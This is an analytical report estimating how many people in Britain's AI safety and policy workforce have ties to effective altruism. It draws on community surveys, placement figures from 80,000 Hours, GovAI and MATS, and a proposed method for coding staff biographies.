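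Coverage may also have been higher among effective altruists who work on AI than among others. Nearly a fifth of respondents came through 80,000 Hours, which focuses on AI, and 59% of those asked said it had been important in getting them involved in EA. If its readers are unusually likely both to take the survey and to work on AI, dividing by average coverage makes the estimate too high.

Some of the 120 would not belong in either the narrow or the broad count of the workforce. Respondents could select more than one cause, and the roughly 630 who answered made 980 selections, including 198 for building the EA movement. A careers adviser at 80,000 Hours who works with aspiring safety researchers could reasonably select both AI risk and movement-building, but the narrow count excludes her employer. This matters more in Britain than in most countries because several of the movement's central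 organisations began there.

The breakdown could also miss people, because it covers only those who said they worked for an EA organisation or did direct work on a cause. An engineer on a DeepMind safety team who gives a tenth of her salary to charity might describe her donations, but not her job, as her contribution. An official who writes AI regulations might not think of that as EA work.

The estimate is closest to the self-description measure, though slightly looser because the survey's invitation was broad. Leah, the hypothetical AISI researcher, would probably have ignored the survey. Dividing by coverage would correct for her absence only if people like her answer about as often as other effective altruists do. If they almost never answer, the number of people who count under the route or funding measures could be well above 120.

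The estimate is also nearly two years old. Zach and Oscar report that the number of people engaging with the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes grew by 20 to 25% in 2025, and McAleese's trends for AI safety jobs show similar growth. If the number of effective altruists working on AI in Britain has grown by 20% a year, it would have risen from 120 to about 170 by late 2026. Dividing the older figure by the size of the 2026 workforce would therefore understate the EA share.

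## What do surveys of AI safety researchers show about their ties to effective altruism?

Asking AI safety workers about effective altruism is a more direct way to find the EA share of the workforce than the EA Survey, which asks effective altruists about their jobs. A random sample of Britain's safety workers would give an estimate of that share without anyone having to guess how much of the movement had replied to a survey. But no list of these workers exists, so researchers often find respondents through forums, funders and training programmes that have EA ties of their own.

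### AE Studio's two surveys

In 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and, separately, about 250 effective altruists. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site with close links to the movement. It gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Alignment researchers had to have current grant funding for their alignment work, and effective altruists had to spend more than five hours a week on a particular cause.

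AE Studio asked alignment researchers and effective altruists about their personalities, moral values, politics and involvement in their own community. It published no figure for how many of the alignment researchers considered themselves effective altruists. One reader asked how AE Studio had dealt with the large overlap between the two communities. AE Studio replied that some overlap was unavoidable, but that the two groups had given very different answers about how involved they were in alignment, which it took as strong evidence that the samples were separate.

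The separation between AE Studio's two samples doesn't show that few alignment researchers are effective altruists, because AE Studio designed its EA survey for people who were not doing technical alignment work. A researcher who was also an effective altruist belonged in the alignment sample, so the samples would have looked separate even if every alignment researcher had been an effective altruist. The other differences between the groups are hard to interpret for the same reason. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one among the alignment researchers and by about two to one among the effective altruists, but that could easily reflect who studies computer science.

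Another reader, who gave up partway through the alignment survey, expected the respondents to be fairly junior, loosely attached to the field and often without a full-time job in it. AE Studio replied that their employers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work, and that about 75% had been doing it for more than a year.

The reader still had a point, because most of the alignment researchers were under 30 and only about 40% had been involved for two years or more. Of the 93 whose participation earned a donation, 63 directed it to AI Safety Camp or MATS, both of which train people who are new to the field. But 18% of the sample said they led an alignment organisation or helped to lead one. The sample was also large for such a small field. The growth shown in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* implies a little under 500 technical safety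 researchers worldwide in 2024, so 125 people would be about a quarter of them.

Few of the 125 respondents seem to have worked in Britain. The only obviously British employer on AE Studio's list was Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed that year. None of the respondents who named their employer worked at Google DeepMind, AISI, GovAI or Apollo Research.

### How people came to the work

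Open Philanthropy's surveys of 2020 and 2023 are more useful, because the foundation asked what had shaped people's careers. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the 2020 survey was by invitation only. Most invitations went to people whom the foundation's staff or advisers knew and expected to do an unusual amount of good. At most 217 people answered any one question. The survey covered longtermist work in general, including pandemic prevention as well as AI. Rose warns that it mainly captured success stories and missed most people who had started pursuing this work and then left.

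Open Philanthropy asked respondents to list whatever had increased their expected positive impact since the age of 11, compared with people of similar ability and background. It told them to think broadly and include influences from outside EA. They then chose the four most important. About 45 to 50% of the 867 choices were related to EA or neighbouring communities.

At least 45% of respondents put something connected with EA or its neighbours among their top four influences, and the true figure could be much higher. The 867 choices average almost exactly four per respondent. The number of people naming an EA influence would be smallest if some had named four and everyone else none, and in that case the share of people would match the share of choices, at 45 to 50%. Any more even spread would raise it.

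This is close to measuring people's route into AI safety, but the question was about doing good rather than entering the field. A respondent could have listed a conference that made her a better manager five years after she started. Open Philanthropy also told respondents that, when making their lists, they needn't worry about whether something else would have had the same effect.

In 2023, 60% of the 329 respondents had a programme or organisation funded by Asya's team among their top four influences. This only roughly measures how many came through EA, because the largest category, university groups, seems to include AI safety clubs as well as EA ones. Two of the people whose careers Asya describes started in Harvard's AI safety group. The 60% may also leave out people who came to the field through books. MacAskill's writing was a top influence for 17 respondents, and the writing of Toby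 Ord, another Oxford philosopher in the movement, was for 12. A further 37 named Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was writing about the dangers of AI before effective altruism had a name. The result could shift by several percentage points depending on whether he counts as an EA influence.

Neither survey has a published British breakdown, so the closest evidence is where respondents studied. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 sample, about 8% took their first degree at Oxford and another 8% at Cambridge, or roughly 35 people in total. Rose reports that student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40 to 55% of the impact that respondents credited to EA groups of any kind. British universities were an important way into the field, but some of their graduates now work in California, and many people in London's AI companies studied abroad.

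These results are also getting old. Rose thinks most of the influences in the 2020 survey date from 2015 to 2018, and Asya says the 2023 survey mainly captured 2020 to 2022. She believes many more people came in through EA before 2023 than do now, when newcomers more often discover AI safety directly. AISI has done all its hiring since then. Its senior researchers may well have entered the field years earlier, but the old figures are probably too high for its junior staff.

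### Who receives the invitation

In a hypothetical workforce of 300 people, 100 came through EA, a true share of 33%. A funder sends out a survey through EA mailing lists and its own grantees. It reaches 60 of those 100 people and 20 of the other 200. Half of each group replies, which gives 30 people from EA and 10 others. The funder finds an EA share of 75%, more than twice the true figure, even though everyone answers honestly. If all 80 replied, the sample would double but the result would still be 75%.

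The size of the error depends on how much likelier the survey was to include someone who came through EA than someone who didn't:

EA odds among respondents = EA odds in the workforce × relative chance of inclusion

The odds here are the number of people from EA divided by the number of others. In the example, the true odds were 100 to 200, or 0.5. People from EA were six times as likely to be included (30% against 5%), so the odds among respondents were 0.5 × 6 = 3, meaning that 75% of respondents were from EA.

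We can reverse the same formula to estimate the EA share of the whole workforce from the 2023 result, assuming that 60% of the people who answered did come through EA. If people from EA were twice as likely as other safety workers to be in the sample, the share would be 43%. If they were three times as likely, it would be 33%, and if five times, 23%. Nobody knows the right multiple, but it was probably above one. Asya says her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that bring people into the field. She adds that respondents may have had programmes funded by her team in mind, because her team was running the survey. The team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data.

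Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey provides direct evidence of this bias. It asked the same question about engagement as that year's EA Survey, and its respondents were much more engaged. Some of the gap is to be expected, since people who do this work for a living are more involved than casual followers, but Open Philanthropy attributed the gap to how it had chosen its respondents.

A smaller survey had the same problem. In 2023 Justen, Base and Li, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote to 54 AI safety experts at organisations including DeepMind and GovAI, and 19 replied. Most of the 19 thought engaging with EA generally made people's AI safety work better. Justen and his colleagues cautioned that experienced staff at their centre knew these experts well, and that those staff were less likely to know anyone who thought EA made the work worse.

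Even a widely shared survey can draw many of its respondents from a single source. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* draws on a survey from early 2021 by AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field. The organiser spread the survey as widely as possible but estimated, from when the replies arrived, that half of them came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. If an EA newsletter had brought in that half instead, the respondents' ties to the movement would presumably have looked much stronger.

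There may also be safety researchers whom none of these channels reach. According to the same analysis, Vael Gates interviewed nearly 100 AI researchers, and only 39% had heard of AI alignment. Most of them presumably weren't safety researchers. But an academic who makes models more reliable could be doing safety work without ever seeing a post on LessWrong, and a survey recruited there would miss her.

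### "Are you an EA?" and "did EA help?"

Even with a perfect sample, the share of researchers with ties to effective altruism would depend on the question asked. *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, by Mjreard, describes a growing number of people who used to identify as effective altruists and now call themselves only "people working on AI safety". They would answer no to "are you an effective altruist?" and yes to "did effective altruism help you enter the field?". Some of this change in how people describe themselves may be deliberate. Most of the experts who responded to Justen, Base and Li's survey agreed that EA-branded organisations wanting to contribute to AI safety should generally drop the brand.

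Neel Nanda's account of his career, one of several that Asya chose to publish, shows how much survey answers can depend on a question's wording. At 14 he read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction by Yudkowsky, and through it found LessWrong and effective altruism. He made friends in the EA group at Cambridge but still expected to go into finance. In his second year, 80,000 Hours gave him careers advice and introduced him to people who worked on AI safety. He nearly accepted a job at Jane Street, a trading firm, but chose a year of safety internships instead. He would surely say yes if asked whether EA had helped, but might name the fan fiction if asked only what had first led him towards the field.

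Giving people a list to choose from also raises the count. After its open question, Open Philanthropy showed the 2020 respondents a list of 34 organisations, works and meeting places, all in or close to EA, and asked how each had affected them. The mildest favourable answer was that it had "slightly helped". Respondents gave some credit to all 34. Leah, the hypothetical AISI researcher, might not have mentioned 80,000 Hours in answer to the open question, but she would probably have ticked "slightly helped" beside its name. Open Philanthropy, which was also on the list, advised readers to mostly ignore its own high score because it had run the survey and knew who had said what.

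The results for 80,000 Hours show how much a figure can depend on who is surveyed and how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, 20% of respondents named it among their top four influences. When 80,000 Hours surveyed its own users in 2022, 61% said it was the EA resource that had influenced their careers most. These users already knew the organisation, and they were comparing it only with other EA resources, not with influences such as family or professors.

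Several training programmes that take people from Britain also survey their participants, but the results they publish tend to be about the training. MATS asked its alumni to rate the parts of the programme, and 72% said that mentorship was the most valuable part or a significant part of the value, while 82% said the same of their peers. AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course later run by BlueDot Impact, asked 61 people about their next steps, and most planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship. Neither set of answers shows whether participants had ties to effective altruism. Asking applicants how they found the programme would be more informative, especially if programmes also recorded where applicants lived and who later hired them.

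### Published guesses

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the EA share of Britain's AI safety and policy workforce, and the only worldwide estimates are informal guesses. The EA Forum post *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* has diagrams of how the two fields relate, with a warning not to interpret them too literally.

The most specific guesses appear in the comments on Koehler (2025), *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*. One commenter, calebp, claimed that the "vast majority" of people doing top-tier work in AI safety are more or less effective altruists. He acknowledged that he knows many effective altruists, which may skew his impression. His claim doesn't fit any of the four measures because he counted people by their values, such as altruism and a willingness to take strange ideas seriously, whether or not they identified with the movement.

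Another commenter, David T, replied that the answer depends on which work counts as "top-tier". If the term means research at small institutes devoted to preventing a catastrophe, one would expect nearly everyone there to be aligned with EA, because the movement has spent years urging people to join them. Researchers who study cultural bias in AI, or its effects on jobs, might look quite different.

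Ben West, who has worked on several AI safety projects, wrote that effective altruists usually seem to make up less than 25% of trust and safety teams at the leading AI companies, but that they had made up more than 80% of the "scrappiest" and least glamorous projects he had worked on. These are one person's impressions, and he didn't say which teams he had in mind or whom he counted as an effective altruist. Trust and safety teams also deal largely with the misuse of existing products, so the 25% figure may not hold for alignment researchers at the same companies.

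Still, the percentage could plausibly be much higher at small projects than at big companies. If so, averaging the employers' percentages would overstate the overall share, because the companies' teams are much larger.

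## How many British jobs can be traced to 80,000 Hours and similar programmes?

Some organisations that help people into AI safety track where those people go next. Their published figures suggest that 80,000 Hours' job board leads to a few dozen British AI safety and policy jobs a year at most, and that the main training programmes add a few dozen more, though some people are counted more than once. These are rough guesses, because the programmes report worldwide totals and name British employers without saying how many people went to each.

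### What 80,000 Hours counts

For years, 80,000 Hours mainly counted "plan changes". Its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) reported 107 by December 2013, more than 60 of them from a survey. A change counted only if someone's confidence in a career path, cause or next step had shifted by at least 20 percentage points and there was a plausible story about how 80,000 Hours had caused the shift.

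Few people can measure their own confidence that finely, and 80,000 Hours' *New definition of a significant plan change* replaced the test with a simpler one. A plan change now counted if someone told 80,000 Hours that it had caused them to change their intended career path in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact. Moving from maths to economics within academia counted, and so did keeping the same career but giving away an extra 10% of one's income. Doing an internship in another field and then returning to the original one did not count. A total on this definition therefore includes donors who never changed jobs and people who meant to change jobs but didn't.

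The new definition also left out what people would have done anyway. 80,000 Hours planned to evaluate that separately every year or two, because it involved harder judgements. By the end of 2022, 80,000 Hours had recorded 604 plan changes and estimated that the true number was closer to 2,000.

In the 2022 user survey by 80,000 Hours, 1,021 respondents said the organisation had increased their impact, but only 266 had taken a different job or graduate course and thought there was at least a 30% chance they would not have done so without its help. Some of those 266 would probably have made the same move anyway, since the threshold allows up to a 70% chance of that.

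According to more recent reports, the 80,000 Hours job board lists about 5,000 vacancies a year, and the organisation knows of 142 people who got an opportunity in 2024 that they found there. It hears about some placements late or never, so it thinks the true figures may be up to three times as high, which would put the 2024 total at up to 426. Its advisers also hold about 1,400 calls a year, but this figure doesn't show how many led to jobs.

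The headhunting service, which 80,000 Hours restarted in 2023, sends employers lists of promising candidates. By its September 2025 review, 80,000 Hours had run 491 searches and knew of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference, about one for every 20 searches.

The newer figures aren't directly comparable. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025 reports that it surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 more job-board placements. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours wrote that its headhunters had helped to place more than 40 people since 2025. "Helped to place" may be a looser standard than the one used for the earlier count of 24, so the larger number doesn't necessarily mean that the headhunting service has become more effective.

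### From worldwide placements to British jobs

The 142 placements are not directly comparable with the 300 or so people in the narrow count of Britain's workforce. They were spread across the world and across causes that include global health and animal welfare. 80,000 Hours also counts volunteer projects and grants, so some of the placements were not jobs, and its later figures include fellowships such as MATS. People also change jobs, so someone who joined GovAI through the board in 2019 may no longer work in AI safety or policy.

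80,000 Hours groups its placements by employer, which doesn't show how many were in Britain. It mentions GovAI and DeepMind among the places where people have found jobs through its job board, but DeepMind hires in several countries.

If half of the 2024 placements were jobs in AI safety or policy, and a quarter of those were in Britain, the same fraction as on McAleese's worldwide list, then the board led to about 18 British jobs that year, or 53 after the threefold correction. Both fractions are guesses, and the first may be too low for later years because 80,000 Hours reorganised the board around AI in 2025.

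*UK Government, AI Security Institute*, a page on 80,000 Hours' job board, has listed six vacancies at a time. The board's *UK Government* page has listed ten more, in a civil service whose work ranges from animal welfare to regulating new technologies. These pages show where the board's users could have applied, but not who was hired. A listing also doesn't make the employer part of the movement, because 80,000 Hours says it endorses the role and not the organisation.

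In the 2025 survey, 80,000 Hours found that applicants from its job board made up about 20.8% of top candidates at the 45 employers that gave usable answers. This is the closest figure to a share of jobs, but it covers candidates rather than hires and isn't specific to Britain or to AI. The survey asked how useful the board was for finding candidates, so it presumably went to employers that advertise there. A government department that fills its AI posts by moving existing officials would have had nothing to report.

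Even an accurate figure for British hires would be weak evidence that people came through effective altruism, because employers usually advertise in several places. A security engineer who searches the web for AISI vacancies may land on the job board, click through to the application form and never learn what effective altruism is. Because an EA organisation provides the board, her use of it counts under the any-tie measure if someone records it, but the route measure counts her only if the board played a material part in her entering the field.

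In the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents called 80,000 Hours important to their getting involved in EA, but they are a different group from the job-board placements. They are effective altruists in any line of work, describing how they joined the movement. One of them might have discovered EA through an 80,000 Hours podcast at 19 and got her job at DeepMind ten years later through her doctoral supervisor. The 59% would include her, although she didn't find her job through the job board, and would leave out the security engineer, who did. 80,000 Hours reports that 34% of respondents to the same survey named it among the largest influences on their ability to have a positive impact. That question is closer to careers, but the survey doesn't cover safety workers who are not effective altruists.

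### One hundred hires

Suppose that British AI safety organisations hire 100 people in a year, and that 20 of them found the vacancy on 80,000 Hours' job board. Ten of the 20 had already had some contact with EA, perhaps through a student group or a conference. Four of the 20 would not have applied without the board, and the other 16 would have seen the advert elsewhere. Suppose also, for simplicity, that none of the other 80 had any link to EA.

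| Question | Hires | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the job through the board? | 20 | 20% |
| Who had contact with EA before seeing the advert? | 10 | 10% |
| Who would not have applied without the board? | 4 | 4% |

All the answers are correct, so 80,000 Hours and a sceptic could both be honest if the first reported 20 placements and the second credited it with four. The 20 measures contribution, meaning that the board was part of how those people got their jobs, while the four measures the counterfactual effect, meaning what would have been different without the board. 80,000 Hours tries to measure the counterfactual effect of its headhunting, which partly explains why so few searches end in a placement that it counts. The 142 job-board placements measure contribution, because a person only needs to have found the opportunity on the board to be counted.

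The four hires may not all be among the ten who had earlier EA contact. People with friends in the movement would often have heard about the vacancy from them, so the board may matter most to applicants without such friends. If only one of the four had earlier contact, nine of the original hires with EA contact would remain without the board, and employers would presumably give the four vacant posts to their next choices. Depending on who those people were, between 9% and 13% of hires would then have had earlier EA contact, compared with 10% before, so closing the board could raise the EA share.

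The 4% is also weak evidence about the effect of the movement as a whole. The ten people with earlier EA contact might never have thought of working in AI safety if they hadn't gone to a student group, even though most of them would have found this advert without the job board.

The assumption that half of the board's users had earlier EA contact is roughly in line with the limited evidence. In 80,000 Hours' 2022 user survey, 61% of respondents had heard of effective altruism before they came across the organisation. But hearing of the movement takes less involvement than having contact with it, and 80,000 Hours advertised the survey on the EA Forum and in EA Facebook groups, where people who know of the movement are overrepresented.

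A job board for another cause shows how much the counterfactual question can matter. Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work in animal protection, reported in *Program 1 achievements* (2022) that eight people had found roles through its board between 2021 and mid-2022. After it interviewed them and adjusted for how important each role was and what would have happened otherwise, the eight placements counted as only 2.7. Some of the reduction reflects the importance of the roles, so it doesn't mean that about five of the eight would have found the same job anyway. The sample is also tiny and comes from a different field, so the ratio shouldn't be applied to AI safety.

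### Where GovAI's fellows and MATS's alumni went

A fellowship is a stronger link than an advert, because it involves months of supervised research and introductions to people in the field. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the number of fellows that year as 74 in the director's note but 81 in the section on training. Two groups were in London and one in Washington. Their members have since joined AISI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others.

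GovAI also takes on research scholars for a year at a time, 15 of them in 2025. Some moved on to AISI or the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. GovAI has also been lending staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which AISI is part of. A scholar on secondment might be listed on GovAI's staff page while working at the department, so a headcount could easily include her twice.

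About 60% of GovAI's past fellows had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Most of the others were in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields. If the same is true of the 2025 fellows, and their three groups were equally large, about 30 fellows from the two London groups would have longer-term jobs in the field. The number in Britain is probably lower, because GovAI also lists American think tanks among the places its fellows went. GovAI has just built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers. If it published the results by country, a count could replace this guess.

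It is harder to say how many of those jobs the fellowship caused. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, and fewer than one in 200 succeeded. People selected from so many applicants would often have done well in AI policy without the fellowship. A better test would compare how many fellows, and how many applicants who narrowly missed a place, were working in the field a year later.

The fellowship could still make a difference by introducing people to employers. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists AISI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience among the organisations that submitted projects for fellows in summer 2026. A fellow who spends three months on a project for AISI has an advantage when AISI next advertises a job.

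GovAI's fellows count as EA under the funding measure because Coefficient Giving is one of GovAI's funders. The route measure requires judging whether GovAI is an EA organisation and whether the fellowship brought each person into the field. An official who already worked on AI policy before taking a fellowship had entered the field by another route.

MATS has more alumni, but many of them are in the United States. MATS says it had trained 446 fellows over four years, and that about 80% of its alumni worked directly on AI safety or security. Among those who had finished before 2025, it counted more than 200 at a group of employers including AISI, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI and RAND. If 22% of the alumni working on safety or security were in Britain, the same share as for the technical jobs on McAleese's list, there would be around 80 of them in the country.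 That could well be too high, because MATS is based mainly in Berkeley. But it also has an office in London, and it says the 36 scholars in its spring 2024 extension programme were spread across London, Berkeley and remote work.

The 80% figure depends on which alumni can be found. In 2024, MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, or 46% of the total, and 78% of them were doing alignment work. The figure for all alumni would be 36% if none of those who didn't reply were doing such work, and 90% if all of them were. It is probably towards the upper end, because *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, which examined a dataset of around 600 alumni of several fellowships, also found that 80% were working in AI safety.

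In reply to the 2024 survey, an alumnus told MATS that Apollo Research would not exist without the programme. If that is true, MATS could claim credit for one founder or for all of Apollo's roughly 35 jobs. The larger claim is reasonable if the question is where the jobs came from. But many of Apollo's staff would presumably have worked on AI safety elsewhere, and some may have had no contact with MATS or effective altruism, so it would be wrong to count all 35 as people who came through EA.

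### Too much credit and too few replies

All these programmes have reasons to count generously. 80,000 Hours doesn't charge for its services, and it presents its placements to potential donors as part of its track record. It is fairly open about the weaknesses of its figures, and warns in its 2025 review that the short format made the review more positive than it would otherwise have been. The figures can still be hard to reconcile. When raising money, 80,000 Hours reported 165 headhunts for 2024, but it later gave 129. It has changed how it tracks some of its work, which may explain the gap.

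MATS also cautions that the 123 replies to its alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025 came mostly from engaged or successful people, whose views of what the programme did for them are subjective.

Several organisations can also fairly claim the same person. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* found 13 people who had done both GovAI's fellowship and one run by ERA in Cambridge, and seven who had done both MATS and ARENA, a training programme in London. Someone might find MATS on the job board, do a GovAI fellowship the following year and then join AISI. She would appear in the records of 80,000 Hours, MATS and GovAI, but she has only one job. Adding the board's 53 jobs to GovAI's 30 and MATS's 80 would count people like her more than once and mix yearly figures with a four-year total.

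The count can also be too low, because some people never report back. 80,000 Hours had recorded 604 plan changes by 2022, which it thought was only about 30% of the number that had happened. It also estimates that people change their plans one to four years after the main year in which they use its services, so many people who read the website in 2024 may not have changed jobs yet. Asking employers finds some of the missing people, as the 181 extra placements suggest, but employers only know where applicants saw the advert if the applicants mention it.

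Missing replies make the number of people too low, while generous counting overstates the programme's effect on each of them, so the two errors don't necessarily cancel out. People whose lives changed because of a careers call are probably more likely to write in than people who clicked on an advert. If so, 80,000 Hours hasn't heard about most of the placements it contributed to, but its help made less difference to those than to the ones it knows about.

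## What can staff biographies at British safety organisations show?

Many safety organisations publish short staff biographies, which a researcher can check for ties to effective altruism without relying on people to answer a survey or report a new job. A past job at the Centre for Effective Altruism, for example, is good evidence of a tie. Many people with ties have biographies that don't mention them, so a count made this way is a minimum. Nobody appears to have published such a count for Britain.

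### A method that others could repeat

The researcher should choose the organisations before reading any biographies, or she may favour those with well-known links to effective altruism. She could start with the eleven organisations in the narrow count, leaving aside AISI because civil servants' biographies raise separate problems. A broader study would add the Cambridge risk centres, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Ada Lovelace Institute.

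She should then pick a date and save every staff page as it stood that day. GovAI had 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025, up from around 30 a year earlier, and expected six more in January, so a count a month later would have been 15% higher. The 40 include people in visiting posts, and GovAI's website lists affiliates as well as staff. For a British count, a sensible rule is to include everyone on the payroll in Britain and exclude board members, affiliates and short-term fellows.

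Names also need matching so that nobody is counted twice. LittleSis' *Leadership & Staff*, a page from a database of connections between people and organisations, lists GovAI's former director as both Allan Dafoe and Allen Dafoe. People with two affiliations, such as GovAI's secondees, could also be counted twice.

The next step is to decide what counts as a tie and to record each kind separately, so that readers can apply the measure they prefer.

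| Evidence | What to record | Measure it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Job at an EA organisation | Employer, role and dates | Any tie, and route if the job came before the safety work |
| Public statement about oneself | Exact words, place and date | Self-description |
| Fellowship | Programme, year and funder | Route and funding |
| Grant | Funder and purpose | Funding |

The researcher also needs a written list of EA organisations. The Centre for Effective Altruism belongs on it. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute is harder to place, because it was a university research centre with close ties to the movement. The simplest solution is to report the total with and without the doubtful organisations.

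Two people should then code every biography without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they code 60. One finds ties in 12 and the other in 14, but only nine of those are the same people. They disagree about eight biographies and agree about 52, or 87%. That sounds impressive, but most biographies contain no tie, so two people guessing at those rates would agree 66% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this problem, corrects for agreement by chance:

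kappa = (0.867 − 0.66) ÷ (1 − 0.66) = 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 0.61 here is respectable, but eight disputed cases matter a lot when there are only about a dozen ties. The coders should discuss those cases, agree on a final figure and publish the original disagreement too.

Coders have to record "no biography" separately from "no tie". Suppose the organisations have 80 staff, 60 of them have biographies, and the coders agree that 12 of those 60 have a tie. That is 20% of staff with biographies, but the share of all staff could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the other 20 has a tie, to 40%, if all of them do.

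### From GovAI to the Ada Lovelace Institute

GovAI's annual report for 2025 contains biographies of its five senior leaders, which allow a very small test of the method. A biography counts here if it includes a past job at an EA organisation. One leader counts because she or he was chief operating officer of Rethink Priorities, which runs the EA Survey. Another managed projects at the Future of Humanity Institute, so he counts only if the institute is classed as an EA organisation. The other three list universities, think tanks and government work. The result is therefore one or two in five. Senior leaders aren't a random sample of GovAI's staff, so neither figure should be applied to the other 35.

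Short biographies can leave out ties to effective altruism (EA). On GovAI's board page, none of the five members' entries includes a job at an EA organisation. Toby Ord's entry lists only his research post at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, although Jones and Klemperer (2022) call him a co-founder of EA in *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and democracy*. Someone who coded members' EA ties from this page alone would therefore find none for Ord.

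A published account of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's founding comes from Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher and critic of effective altruism. He told Jones and Klemperer that two former public servants founded it with EA funding after Ord converted them to effective altruism. If that is right, both founders count under the route and funding measures. But Kemp was describing other people's beliefs, so a coder should look for the founders' own accounts before recording anything about them. Even if confirmed, his account would be weak evidence of whether a policy researcher who joined last year came through effective altruism.

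A researcher who read only staff pages might miss that the founder of Apollo Research came through an EA grant and MATS, a route described in a funder's blog post. Apollo's other employees could have similar histories that nobody has written up. MATS's alumni records would help to find them, if the researcher searched those records for every employer.

Ties to EA are probably rarer at the Ada Lovelace Institute. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity founded in 1943, set it up in 2018 to study how data and AI affect society, and neither the funder nor the subject has much to do with EA. A count is still needed, since someone who discovered the movement as a student could easily work there.

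### Two researchers at one Cambridge centre

Working at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is not enough to count someone as EA, even though the centre studies threats to humanity's survival, a subject many effective altruists care about. Haydn Belfield and Luke Kemp, who both worked there in 2022, show why.

In CSER's *Meet researcher Haydn Belfield*, Belfield recalls getting a book on existential risk for Christmas in 2003, written by Martin Rees, one of the centre's founders. He read more about the subject while studying at Oxford, then took his first job at the Centre for Effective Altruism. He later worked for Labour MPs and, part-time, for Oxford's Global Priorities Project. In 2016 he applied for a job he saw advertised at CSER.

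He clearly has a tie to effective altruism, but his route is harder to code. He became interested in the subject years before the movement had a name, and he found the vacancy through an ordinary advertisement. But CSER wanted someone with experience of policy, fundraising and research, and his years at the Centre for Effective Altruism, where he was the first development director, presumably helped. Coders could reasonably disagree about whether the movement was a material part of his route.

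The result also depends on which biography the coder finds. Haydn Belfield, for example, could be coded as a yes, a maybe or a no. CSER's biography of him includes his job at the Centre for Effective Altruism, near the end. The Conversation's includes the Global Priorities Project but not the Centre for Effective Altruism, so a coder would need to know that the two were connected. The University of Cambridge's biography includes neither.

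On the EA Forum, where he writes as HaydnBelfield, he once introduced himself as a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism and invited messages from anyone "interested in politics and EA". That comes close to calling himself an effective altruist, but he doesn't use the label, so a strict coder would want a plainer statement before counting him under the self-description measure.

CSER's biography *Luke Kemp* covers his doctorate in international relations, his honorary post at the Australian National University and his time as an economist, but doesn't mention effective altruism. Yet Kemp told Jones and Klemperer that he had become involved with the EA community in Australia in 2017 because it covered subjects he already cared about. He then drifted away, put off by what he saw as hero-worship and an unwillingness to question key ideas.

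He said he was "more or less forced" to get involved with effective altruism again at the end of 2018, because effective altruists were the main funders of research on catastrophic risk and their approach dominated the field. He spent much of the next four years talking to them, presenting his work and reading theirs. By late 2022 he was accusing the movement's leaders of wanting the most knowledgeable people, meaning themselves, to run the world. He also said that he used GiveWell, a charity evaluator with roots in the movement, and that the movement might have done more good than harm so far.

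Kemp talks about effective altruists as a group he doesn't belong to, so he shouldn't count under the self-description measure, though he does under the any-tie measure. If he is right that hardly anyone can study catastrophic risk without dealing with effective altruists, then nearly everyone in his field would count under the any-tie measure too, including the movement's critics.

### What biographies leave out, and what looks like a tie

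Most of the ways people encounter effective altruism don't belong in a professional biography. Few researchers would mention a student group they attended ten years ago or a careers call with 80,000 Hours. Leah, the hypothetical AISI researcher, would probably list her degree and perhaps her fellowship, but not the articles that first interested her.

Some people may also leave ties out on purpose, especially since FTX collapsed in November 2022, but it is hard to tell whether an omission is deliberate. Belfield, who joined CSER in January 2017, is an example. His biography on CSER's page says he has been there five years, which dates it to about 2022, and it lists his job at the Centre for Effective Altruism. The University of Cambridge's version says six years, which dates it to about 2023, and leaves the job out. The timing looks suspicious, but the later version also omits his work for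 the Labour Party and his Oxford degrees, so the job may have been cut only for length.

A larger comparison could separate the two explanations. A researcher could use saved copies of staff pages from before and after the collapse to check whether EA jobs disappeared from biographies more often than other jobs of the same age. If 30% of the EA jobs had disappeared but only 10% of the others, some people, or their employers, had probably removed EA jobs deliberately.

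Searching beyond staff pages turns up more ties to effective altruism, but also more false ones. The short biography on Belfield's forum profile gives only his job at CSER, but the profile also shows 226 comments, which is good evidence of contact with the movement. A single comment would be much weaker evidence, because critics use the forum too.

Funding is probably the largest source of false positives. GovAI's funders in 2025 included Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and people donating through Giving What We Can. All 40 of its staff therefore count under the funding measure, but that does not show that all 40 came through effective altruism.

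Shared events can mislead in the same way. Labour for the Long Term, a group that wants the Labour Party to pay more attention to long-term risks, launched at the party's 2022 conference. Jones and Klemperer (2022) wrote in *Does ‘Longtermism’ belong in Labour?* that the group had emerged from the EA movement. Kemp spoke at the launch, but so did an MP, a former Welsh minister and a *Financial Times* journalist. Counting everyone who spoke there as tied to EA would include all of them.

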